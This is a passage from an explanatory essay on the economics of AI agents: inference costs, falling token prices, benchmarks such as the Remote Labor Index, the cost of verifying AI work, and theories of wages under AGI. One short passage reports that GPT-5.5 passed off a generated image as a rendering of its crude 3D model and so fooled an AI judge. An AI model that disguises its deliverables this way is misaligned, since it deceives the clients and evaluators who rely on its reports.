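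Ord found the OpenAI costs suspiciously high. METR had apparently estimated them from the price of an older model, o1, and the true figures could be several times lower. The chart also covers few models, and Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date. The chart is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent's hourly cost rises steeply near the limit of its ability, but weaker evidence for his suggestion that the best agents cost more per hour as they improve.

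His comparison also treats an eight-hour task as worth eight times as much as a one-hour task. A commenter in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* doubts this. A firm might pay more for an agent that can finish a whole project alone than for the same hours of work split into pieces that a manager has to assign and combine. In that case, a higher hourly rate could still be worthwhile.

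*Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses another of Ord's ideas to explain why long tasks may stay expensive. It treats an agent as having a half-life, a length of task h at which its success rate is 50%, and assumes that the rate halves again with each further h. The chance of finishing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), so the expected cost per success grows exponentially, while a person's wages grow only in proportion to the time. If one attempt costs r times less than the person would, and checking is free, the agent is cheaper only when

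t < h × log₂(r)

With a half-life of one hour and attempts at a tenth of the human cost, the limit is 3.3 hours. It would rise to 6.6 hours if tokens became ten times cheaper, and to 33 if the half-life became ten times longer. The post concludes that price cuts alone can't extend the limit much. Its author later revised the model after a comment from Ord. The simple version assumes that the agent starts over whenever it fails, which makes the limit too strict for work that a firm can inspect in stages. If someone can check the work every hour, a mistake in the fifth hour means redoing one hour of work instead of five.

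Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds to a related argument by Ord. It accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that every customer has to pay for those steps, but argues that the cost of any fixed capability falls fast. If so, a task that is too expensive to give to an agent when agents can first do it may soon be cheap.

### How fast prices are falling

Estimates of the annual fall in price at a given level of performance range from 40% to a factor of 900, largely because researchers have measured different prices. An early estimate, included in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, used the price per token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used the price of running a whole benchmark (a standard set of test questions), so their figures include any extra tokens that newer models use. Roodman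 and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index for the whole market, like those statistical agencies use for computers.

| Study | What it follows | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a given benchmark score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
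| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of reaching a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | List price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times (40%) |

Reasoning explains part of the gap between the per-token estimate and the others, because a model with a lower price per token can still cost more per question if it writes much more before it answers. The level of performance matters too. On a test of graduate-level science, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. Roodman and Bye found a similar pattern over time. Costs fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new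 and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. A study that includes many newly reached scores will therefore show a faster fall.

In one of their examples, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on the same science test in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

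Zhu finds a slower price decline partly because he includes everything on sale, not only the cheapest option. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, their estimated rates of decline also dropped by almost half. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in Zhu's data the lowest price for a model in what had been the top quarter of the market fell by only 57% a year. His period is also later, and his index shows no fall from January to July 2026.

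The 40% figure is also uncertain. The central estimate ranges from 29% to 59%, depending on how Zhu handles errors in measuring capability and whether he excludes six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. Under all of these choices, the fall comes entirely from better models arriving at similar prices, and the average list price rose slightly. OpenAI's prices fit this pattern. GPT-6 Sol is a better model than GPT-5, but its output costs $10 per million tokens, the same as the GPT-5 price in Epoch AI's example.

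None of this evidence shows how the price of a completed task has changed. The first version of Zhu's paper, in August 2026, included a result on this, but he withdrew the result in November because the data didn't support it. His three estimates now range from a fall of 38% a year to a rise of 120%, and none is distinguishable from no change. The main problem is that he had only one count of each model's tokens per task, taken in mid-2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold estimate, so he can't use them to test that estimate.

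Meanwhile, the cost of using the best available model has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running leading models on benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, as the models grew larger and reasoned for longer. They cite a test on which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* similarly notes that reasoning models do better the more a customer spends on running them, even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper.

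The rate at which prices fall matters to the rented-worker argument because it determines how long a newly automated job stays expensive. If GPT-5 really cost $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the cost of that work would fall to $12 an hour in one year if prices fell tenfold annually, or in 17 months if they fell fivefold annually. At Zhu's rate of 40% a year, it would take four and a half years, assuming that rate applied to whole tasks.

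All of these studies leave out the cost of checking the AI's work. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article called the cost of retries, review and human approval "the price of trust" and expected it to fall much more slowly than the price of AI. The bug-fixing example supports this, since making $10 of tokens 13 times cheaper lowers the cost of an accepted fix by less than a third, from $60 to about $42. Better models would save more because they would succeed more often and need less review.

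### What a copy costs to run and what it rents for

The price of a copy can also differ from the cost of running it. Suppose each copy costs $2 an hour to run, however many are running, and a provider can run up to 1,000 at once. Customers have 300 jobs worth $90 an hour to them, 700 worth $40, and 5,000 worth $5. The provider can rent out all 1,000 copies at just under $40 an hour, so it has no reason to charge less. With capacity for only 300 copies, it could charge nearly $90. With capacity for 6,000, it would have to charge less than $5 to rent them all out.

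If copies of an AI were scarce but could replace $75-an-hour engineers, the price of renting one could rise close to $75 an hour, minus the cost of checking its work. Most of the saving would go to the provider or the owners of the chips, and wages would depend partly on the price of computing power.

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for chips still exceeded supply, although the hardware's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Token volume on the APIs for Google's own models had grown more than fourfold over a similar period. If demand across the industry has been rising about as fast as supply, that would help explain why Zhu found no fall in prices in early 2026, but one company's volume is weak evidence of industry-wide demand.

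Competition pushes prices down. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks. Open-weight models also limit the premium these companies can charge for having the best model. Gundlach and colleagues expect competition among providers to keep the price of running an open-weight model close to the cost of the chips, and they estimate that its performance is only a few months to a year behind the leaders. Open-weight models do much less to hold down prices during a chip shortage, because the shortage makes them more expensive to run too.

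List prices may also be below cost. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies cover large losses with investors' money, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy that will end. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* argues that cheaper capabilities don't guarantee lower prices for users, since they buy a whole product and developers' costs at the frontier are still rising. A provider that runs short can also limit how much flat-rate subscribers use without changing the price. Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, after one subscriber on a $200 plan used tokens worth tens of thousands of dollars.

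In March 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was planning agents at $2,000 to $20,000 a month, with the highest price for doctoral-level research. This is the clearest sign that a provider hoped to price copies like workers, since $24,000 to $240,000 a year looks more like a range of salaries than of computing costs. An AI worker that used 8 million tokens a day, the top of Epoch AI's range, would need only about $1,700 of GPT-6 Sol output a month. OpenAI charged far less than the reported prices for the general-purpose agent it released in July 2025, which came with ChatGPT subscriptions at $20 to $200 a month.

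Heavy users who pay for tokens can spend as much as the reported prices anyway. At $600 a day each, OpenAI's researchers use about $12,600 of tokens in a working month, or $150,000 a year. Someone who used $7,000 every working day would reach $1.75 million a year. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, but when chips are scarce, it gives up whatever customers would have paid for the same capacity. For an outside firm that pays a researcher $150,000 a year, spending $600 a day on tokens would double the cost of the position, and the agents would have to double the researcher's useful output to justify it.

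## Testing whether an AI worker can replace a human one

AI companies sell work by the task, while most firms hire people to do whole jobs. A company that could buy every task in an accountant's week for a few dollars might still need an accountant to decide which tasks to order and to notice wrong answers. Cheap copies of an AI would then make accountants more productive without replacing them.

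### Two predictions

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that by about 2027 firms could hire a drop-in remote worker, an AI that can take over a remote job without anyone redesigning the job. The firm would introduce the AI to its projects and ways of working, as it does with any new hire. The AI would then message colleagues, use the same software as them, and work independently for weeks to finish a large project. He thought the chatbots of 2024 lacked knowledge of the firm, the ability to work on one problem for a long time, and the ability to use a computer.

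He also thought the economic effect might come suddenly. Fitting a half-capable model into a business takes a lot of effort, so many firms would still be working on it when the drop-in worker arrived and made the effort unnecessary.

In *The shape of AGI*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak expected AI to match people on average but have different strengths and weaknesses from any person. GPT-4 could beat the median student in 20 college-level exams, yet it lost at tic-tac-toe and didn't recognize that it had lost. Barak argued that a model at "50% human performance" is better than people at some parts of a job and much worse at others, and that its performance on those parts improves at different rates as the model gets larger.

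Barak thought firms would reorganize their work around AI instead of swapping workers one for one. He gave the example of translation, where usable software had existed for years. Agencies had moved to having software write a first draft and a translator correct it, and the software still fell short on legal documents. He also used self-driving cars to show how slow the last step can be, since a car that handles 99% of situations still needs a driver for the rest. He thought the whole adjustment might take a decade or two.

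A reader objected that Barak had underestimated how new skills build on each other. In 2021, researchers estimated that a GPT-type model would need 10^35 parameters, far more than anyone could build, to score 40% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Two years later, GPT-4 scored 73% by working step by step and running code. Barak accepted that such discoveries speed up progress but didn't think they changed its general shape.

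If Aschenbrenner is right, scores on very different kinds of work should reach human level around the same time, and an AI in a given role should need no more supervision than a new colleague. Barak's view implies that scores will stay uneven as the average rises, and people will keep the parts of each job that AI does badly.

### How long a task an AI can finish

METR also uses its records of how long skilled people take on software tasks to measure how long a task each model can finish. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

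success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is much shorter. In METR's first results, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a β of 1. On the same curve, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds or less.

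The 50% horizon has grown very fast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and few of its tasks are that long. It also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

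With a β of 1, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would mean an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of ten minutes, which is further from Aschenbrenner's worker than the 16-hour figure sounds. A firm can tolerate a 50% failure rate only if it can tell which tasks failed. The test tasks are also mainly software tasks that a computer can score, so the horizon may be very different for other work.

### Why scores on tasks and projects disagree

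*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three tests that cover more kinds of work. One of them, OpenAI's GDPval, has 1,320 tasks that experts created for 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for a medical equipment customer or a report on an insurance claim. Other experts compare the AI's work with a person's and choose the one they prefer. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%.

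APEX-Agents, from the recruitment company Mercor, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. It gives the agent a file system cluttered with material from unrelated projects, and an AI grades the answer against a list of required facts.

The third test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 real projects, most from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music, games and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

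| Test | Average human time | What the agent is given | Top score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Only what the task needs | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Much more than the task needs | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Only what the project needs | 4% |

The 74% and 4% results can both be right, because a project fails if any essential part fails. If a project had ten independent parts and an agent got each one right 74% of the time, it would complete about 5% of projects. Mazeika and colleagues found many failures of this sort in the first round. Agents delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or a house that looked different from one view to the next. About 36% of the deliverables were incomplete, and 18% had corrupt or unusable files.

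But task length explains only part of the gap. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, yet models score much lower on it than on GDPval, although its developers refined the tasks to make them hard for models. When the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped the freelance projects by how long they took people, success didn't fall as the projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. METR's curve therefore doesn't fit this work, and a model's time horizon can't be used to estimate how much of it the model could take over.

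The kind of work also matters. GDPval mostly asks for research and writing, which AI models are heavily trained on, while most of the freelance projects need pictures, sound or 3D models. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* also notes that GDPval describes each task in detail, whereas freelance clients leave details out. An experienced designer fills them in from a sense of what clients usually want.

### The rise on the Remote Labor Index

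The best agent in the first round, in October 2025, was Manus, which successfully completed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were mostly cheap ones. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the record to 15.8%. On 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article that reproduces the top of the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, a difference of one project.

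Better equipment accounts for part of this increase. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, not far below the median freelancer's price. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% even though it also had more software and a much longer time limit than the first agents, so the models themselves must have improved a great deal.

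This is much faster than Barak's comparison with a decade or two of adjustment would suggest, although he was writing about adoption, not test scores. It also looks sudden, since Fable 5.1 had scored only 17.9%. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) instead found that AI ability improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. It used over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI output on text-based tasks.

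Steady progress on tasks can produce a sharp rise in the share of projects that a client will accept. In the ten-part example, raising an agent's success rate on each part from 80% to 90% would raise the share of finished projects from 11% to 35%. The same could happen with jobs, since a job consists of many projects, and that would support Aschenbrenner's case for a sudden change.

However, the ranking provides little evidence about that higher level, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, along with work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a site's position in search results. Even an agent that completed every project in the index would not have shown that it could manage a project.

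### What happened when agents got larger jobs

The most impressive case so far came in July 2026, when AI agents took 11 days to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. One engineer supervised them. The job came to 535,496 lines of code, or almost 49,000 a day. To read them all in that time, the engineer would have had to read 1.7 lines a second for eight hours a day.

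The engineer must have relied on other ways of checking, and a port offers unusually good ones. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and developers can run the same tests on both. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic, which owns Bun, similarly credits its newest model with helping its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. These projects saved a huge amount of labour, but they had complete specifications, and engineers still chose them and took responsibility for the results.

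An AI's research can't be compared with an old program. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. The agents did all the engineering themselves, and programming wasn't the reason they failed. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be strict judges of work on their own questions.

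In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it and setting the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A success rate that includes those tasks measures how well a person and an agent work together. The firm has to keep someone available who understands the task well enough to step in.

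Such partnerships can still be very productive. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November post by the blogger thezvi, cited an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. At 1.9, the company would do nearly two years of research in one year, but it might still need all of its researchers.

Fable 5.2 could satisfy a freelance client on two projects in five, but it didn't meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee in the trial mentioned earlier, where it was one of six models tested (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tried the model before its release, calls it "Jagged AGI" in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on his site One Useful Thing. Given a single instruction to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local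 governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. Mollick still finds areas where it falls well behind people, though simple errors are no longer the reason. His definition of AGI requires it to match experts only at intellectual tasks on a computer, which he notes leaves out most jobs.

The evidence so far fits Barak's view of how AI would enter work better than it fits Aschenbrenner's. AI agents' skills are still uneven, and they have had their largest successes on projects that engineers arranged to suit them. But Aschenbrenner's date hasn't passed, and he was more accurate than Barak about the speed of progress.

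### Learning a particular job

An accountant in her second year at a firm knows which clients send their papers late and which figures the director always questions. She learned much of this by making mistakes and hearing about them. A copy of an AI model has that knowledge only if someone has written it down.

METR's first paper on time horizons gives some idea of how much faster people work when they know a project. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who regularly maintained the code. METR bases its horizons mostly on the times of skilled people who are new to the project, so an eight-hour task on that scale might take the experienced employee an AI would have to replace between half an hour and an hour and a half.

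Running more copies doesn't speed up this learning, because the chances to learn come only as the work happens. A firm closes its monthly accounts twelve times a year, and a thousand copies would see the same twelve closings. They could study old records faster than any person, but records leave out much of what people say to each other and most of the reasons for their decisions.

Developers can give an agent a file of notes that it updates after every session, or train a model further on a firm's own material. Notes help only if the agent recognizes what will matter later, and long notes take up working memory, so a server can run fewer copies. If developers can get agents to reliably retain what they learn, every copy could start with what one copy had learned. This would be a great advantage over human accountants, whom a firm has to train separately.

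### Checking the work

More copies also produce more work for someone to check. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes per report and checks 24 a day, a thousand reports a day would need 42 reviewers, and ten thousand would need 417. The cost of checking can matter more to the firm than the price of the tokens, and the firm may run out of people able to check the work before it runs out of copies.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds a theory of the whole economy on this limit. It describes a race between the cost of automating a task, which falls exponentially, and the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human attention. Let m_A be the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a person's wage, and m_H the share whose results people can check at an affordable cost. The paper calls the difference the measurability gap:

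Δm = m_A − m_H

Suppose AI is cheaper than people on 60 tasks out of 100, people can afford to check 50, and 40 tasks are in both groups. The gap between the two totals is 10 tasks, but AI can do 20 tasks cheaply that nobody can afford to check. If AI became cheaper on all 100 tasks, that number would rise to 50, and only cheaper checking could reduce it.

The paper predicts that firms will use AI for the unchecked tasks anyway, because the output will look good on whatever they measure. It warns of a "Hollow Economy" in which recorded output is high but much of it is of little use to anyone. To prevent this, it recommends investment in tools that help experts follow what agents do, and liability rules that make firms pay for rare but serious failures.

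Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 447* that he enjoyed the paper but wondered whether it was "theory slop". He suspected that AI had written parts of it and that the economic theory was there more for show than to support the argument. The equations add little to the verbal claim, since they assume the limit on human checking and don't estimate its size.

The limit may also be looser than the paper assumes. Computers can already check some work completely. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form that software can verify line by line. Checking can also be quick when people have to do it. The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average to assess projects that had taken a freelancer 29 hours. But they had the freelancer's finished work to compare against, which a client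 wouldn't have, and the index left out work that was hard to evaluate.

The Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI judge could get around this limit. It built one and tuned it to accept older models' projects at the same rate as human evaluators. On newer models, the judge accepted far too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead of rendering its crude 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which is the kind of work that agents do badly.

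A thousand copies of this judge would probably pass the same picture. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, and critic agents helped the workers improve their output before anyone graded it. So AI review can reduce the number of bad results that reach a person, but in this test it couldn't replace the person's final decision.

### Which jobs an AI can take over now

An AI can replace a person one for one, without a change in the job, when four conditions hold:

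1. The work comes in separate orders that a capable stranger could complete from the written brief and the files.
2. The AI completes enough of them to be cheaper than a person after the cost of failed attempts.
3. The customer can check the result quickly, or loses little if it is wrong.
4. Nobody depends on the worker to remember earlier work, deal with other people or answer for the outcome.

Few salaried jobs meet all four, but many small freelance orders do, including orders for logos, sound effects, short reports, simple interactive charts and data collected from websites. These are among the projects that agents did best in the Remote Labor Index. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting business in contracts of $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu).

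Larger freelance projects are changing as Barak expected. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet Index* for September 2026, 36.6% of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to fix or finish AI-produced work, much as translators correct a machine's draft. *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets, took more hours and combined tasks in new ways. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, but it is consistent with the freelancers' answers.

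A higher score on the Remote Labor Index would show that AI can fill more orders of this kind, but not that it can do salaried jobs, because every project in the index comes with a complete brief and involves no colleagues. A firm could test this by giving an AI an ordinary vacancy, without changing the job, and recording for six months how many hours people spend briefing it, correcting it and checking its work. If those hours fall to what a human employee in the same post would need, and other firms get the same result, AI will be able to serve as a drop-in remote worker in that job.

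## Working out the effect on wages and growth

An AI that could fill an ordinary vacancy would compete with the people who do that job now, and its owner could run more copies as fast as the owner could get chips. Economists studied this situation decades before language models existed. Most expect total output to rise a great deal, but they disagree about the effect on wages.

### Copying workers until pay falls to the running cost

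In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what would happen if engineers could scan a person's brain and run it as software, creating what he called an upload. In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer.

1. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. It can borrow the money for its computer and repay the loan out of its fees.
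2. The copy already knows contract law, so it starts taking clients at once. With more lawyers competing for the same clients, fees fall slightly.
3. If fees are still above the lowest income she would accept for a copy, including the loan payments, she agrees to another.
4. She stops when fees have fallen to that level.

A few lawyers willing to do this would bring down fees for the whole profession. There would be more contract lawyers than before, many of them copies of the same person, but those who wanted higher fees would lose their clients.

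Hanson returned to the scenario in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls the uploads "ems". In a passage quoted in Econlib's review, he concludes that pay would fall to nearly the full cost of the hardware that runs an em if enough ems are willing to copy themselves and they haven't organized to avoid competing with each other. Most of the extra pay for talent would disappear too, because a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a mediocre one.

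The provider of rented AI decides both matters. It doesn't need a copy's consent, so the first assumption is easier to meet. The second is harder, because a provider that owns every copy of the best model has no reason to make them compete on price. Pay falls to the running cost only if rival providers have similar models and enough chips.

Training also keeps pay above the running cost. Hanson told Gizmodo that pay in each type of job would have to cover the hardware, a share of the cost of training for that job, and whatever extra it takes to get a second em to compete. Suppose hardware costs $2 an hour and training costs $10 million. If 10,000 copies each work 2,000 hours, training adds 50 cents an hour. If there is only enough work for 100 copies, it adds $50 an hour. Rare specialisms could therefore stay expensive long after common jobs became cheap.

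Ems are also an extreme case because they can do whatever people can do. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that people and machines are more likely to keep separate jobs when they are very different. Current AI models, with their uneven skills, are much less like people than ems would be.

His article *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) allows for such differences. It ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers, and computers take over the jobs where the human advantage is smallest. In the job at the border between those done by computers and those done by people, the same work must cost the same whether a person or a computer does it. If computers cost $2 an hour and people are five times as productive in that job, people earn $10 an hour.

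As computers get cheaper, the border moves to jobs where people have a larger advantage. Pay rises if that advantage grows faster than the price of computers falls. Hanson gives an example in which computers go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years, while output per person grows 22% a year. The human advantage at the border triples, but computer prices halve every two years, falling to a quarter. People's pay therefore falls by 25% over the four years (3 × 1/4 = 3/4). Once people have no jobs left where their advantage is much larger, pay falls about as fast as computer prices.

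### The price of compute as a ceiling on pay

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025, derives a similar limit in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume. His two main assumptions are that, for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute (computing power) can eventually do what a person does, and that the world's stock of compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, he assumes that computers control machines.

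He then divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, and its price rises without limit if the amount of it stays fixed while the economy expands. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Crafts, hospitality and live performance may be supplementary.

People and compute can both do any kind of work:

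amount of work done = hours of human labour + compute used ÷ α

Here α is the compute needed to reproduce one hour of a person's work. It may be low for bookkeeping and very high for therapy, where a computer has to make up for the lack of a human presence.

Restrepo shows that the economy eventually uses compute for all bottleneck work. Suppose only people did one essential task. The number of people is roughly fixed, so the supply of that task would be too, while compute multiplied everything else. The task would become so valuable that diverting compute to it would be worthwhile, however much it took. People can still do essential work alongside AI, but the economy no longer depends on them for it.

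After that, an hour of human labour is worth the compute it saves. If reproducing an accountant's hour takes ten units of compute, her hour at work frees ten units for something else. Add up the compute that would be needed to reproduce everyone's work and call it C. If all work is of the bottleneck type, then

output = A × (Q + C)

where Q is the stock of compute and A is what one more unit of it produces. Supplementary work that people keep adds a further amount, but a limited one. Output is therefore linear in compute, meaning that each extra unit adds the same amount as the one before.

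People's total pay is A × C, which doesn't depend on Q, the amount of compute. Suppose A is $1 and C is 100. With 100 units of compute, output is $200 and labour receives $100, or half. With 9,900 units, output is $10,000 and labour still receives $100, now 1% of the total. Labour's share tends to zero because the rest of output grows, without anyone having to take a pay cut.

For a single job, the ceiling on pay is easy to calculate:

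highest hourly wage = tokens needed to do an hour's work × price per token

If AI can do an hour of a person's job with a million tokens, at $10 per million, no employer will pay a person more than $10 for that hour. This wage ceiling rises to $100 if the price of compute rises tenfold, and falls to $1 if a better model needs only 100,000 tokens at the original price. Failed attempts and checking raise the ceiling because they add to the cost of each usable result.

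The ceiling applies only where AI can do the whole job. The $10 price is close to what OpenAI charges now, but it doesn't limit engineers' salaries while firms still need engineers. Once the ceiling applies, it also limits pay for supplementary work. A wedding singer, for example, keeps her job only while she charges less than the compute it would take to replace her, because couples would otherwise use the compute.

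Restrepo also argues that people's total wages can't end up below what they were before AGI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they had before, they would produce their old wages. If they earned less than that outside the zone, the economy would gain by moving them there, which is impossible if competitive markets already allocate everyone efficiently. Some people could still lose while others gained more. The argument also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs, since workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for any scarce land or energy they needed.

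The fall in labour's share could take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 FLOP/s and a human brain's at 10^15 to 10^18. Even at the lowest figure, eight billion brains have 8,000 times the capacity of all the world's chips. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would take 13 years to match the brains, or 23 at the highest figure. AI that needed less computing than a brain, as GPT-5 does, would shorten that time.

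### Whether comparative advantage would protect pay

Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work they are best at relative to the other things they could do. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because he would otherwise spend time typing that he could spend making deals.

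The main example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* is a doctor's appointment. An hour with a human doctor creates $200 of value, and an hour with an AI doctor creates $1,000. But the same computing power could create $2,000 of value by running an AI electrical engineer. Using it for medicine would create $1,000 less, so the AI does engineering and the human doctor continues to see patients.

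How much the doctor earns depends on how scarce compute is. The AI is five times as good at medicine, so matching an hour of her work takes a fifth of an hour of compute. While compute earns $2,000 an hour in engineering, that fifth costs $400, so she is cheaper even at her full $200. If so many chips come into use that the last one earns only $500 an hour in any job, a fifth costs $100, and she has to work for $100 or less. If compute falls to $50, she gets at most $10, even though her comparative advantage is still in medicine.

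Smith thinks compute would remain expensive however much of it there was, because a richer society would spend more on AI, and demand for its most valuable uses would push up the price of compute without limit. In Restrepo's equations, the value of compute settles at a constant, A. Extra compute expands all the essential tasks together, so each added unit produces as much as the last, but no more. Wages then stay flat as the economy grows, unless people keep some essential task that compute can't do.

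Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that comparative advantage doesn't even guarantee a living wage. It shows that people and AI both gain from specializing and trading, but the human gain could be too small to buy food. His own case starts from a common formula for output, in which L is labour, K is physical capital such as factories and roads, and A is now the level of technology:

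Y = A × L^a × K^b

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

AGI that can do any job counts as labour, so running more of it raises L. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, ten times as much labour with the same capital cuts wages by 60%, because more workers share the same factories. If capital also grows tenfold, wages return to where they started. Barnett's short-term worry is that companies can build chips much faster than, say, railways.

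In the long term, he is more concerned about land and energy, which investment can't expand in the same way. Suppose land accounts for a tenth of production, so that a = 0.6 and b = 0.3. Ten times as much labour and capital on the same land lowers wages by 21%. A millionfold increase lowers them by 75%, unless technology makes everything four times as productive, which would cancel the loss.

Barnett accepts that technology could outpace scarcity for many years. He argues that it can't do so forever, since growth of 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. Human wages would then fall towards the cost of keeping an AI running, which could be less than the cost of keeping a person alive. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

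The 30,000-year calculation only weakly supports a forecast about the next century. Under the formula above, modest technical progress would offset even an enormous increase in labour. The formula assumes that land's share of income stays fixed, and wages would fall faster if land became harder to do without. But Barnett's odds are guesses, as he says himself, and the earlier ones depend mainly on AI growing faster than the physical capital it works with.

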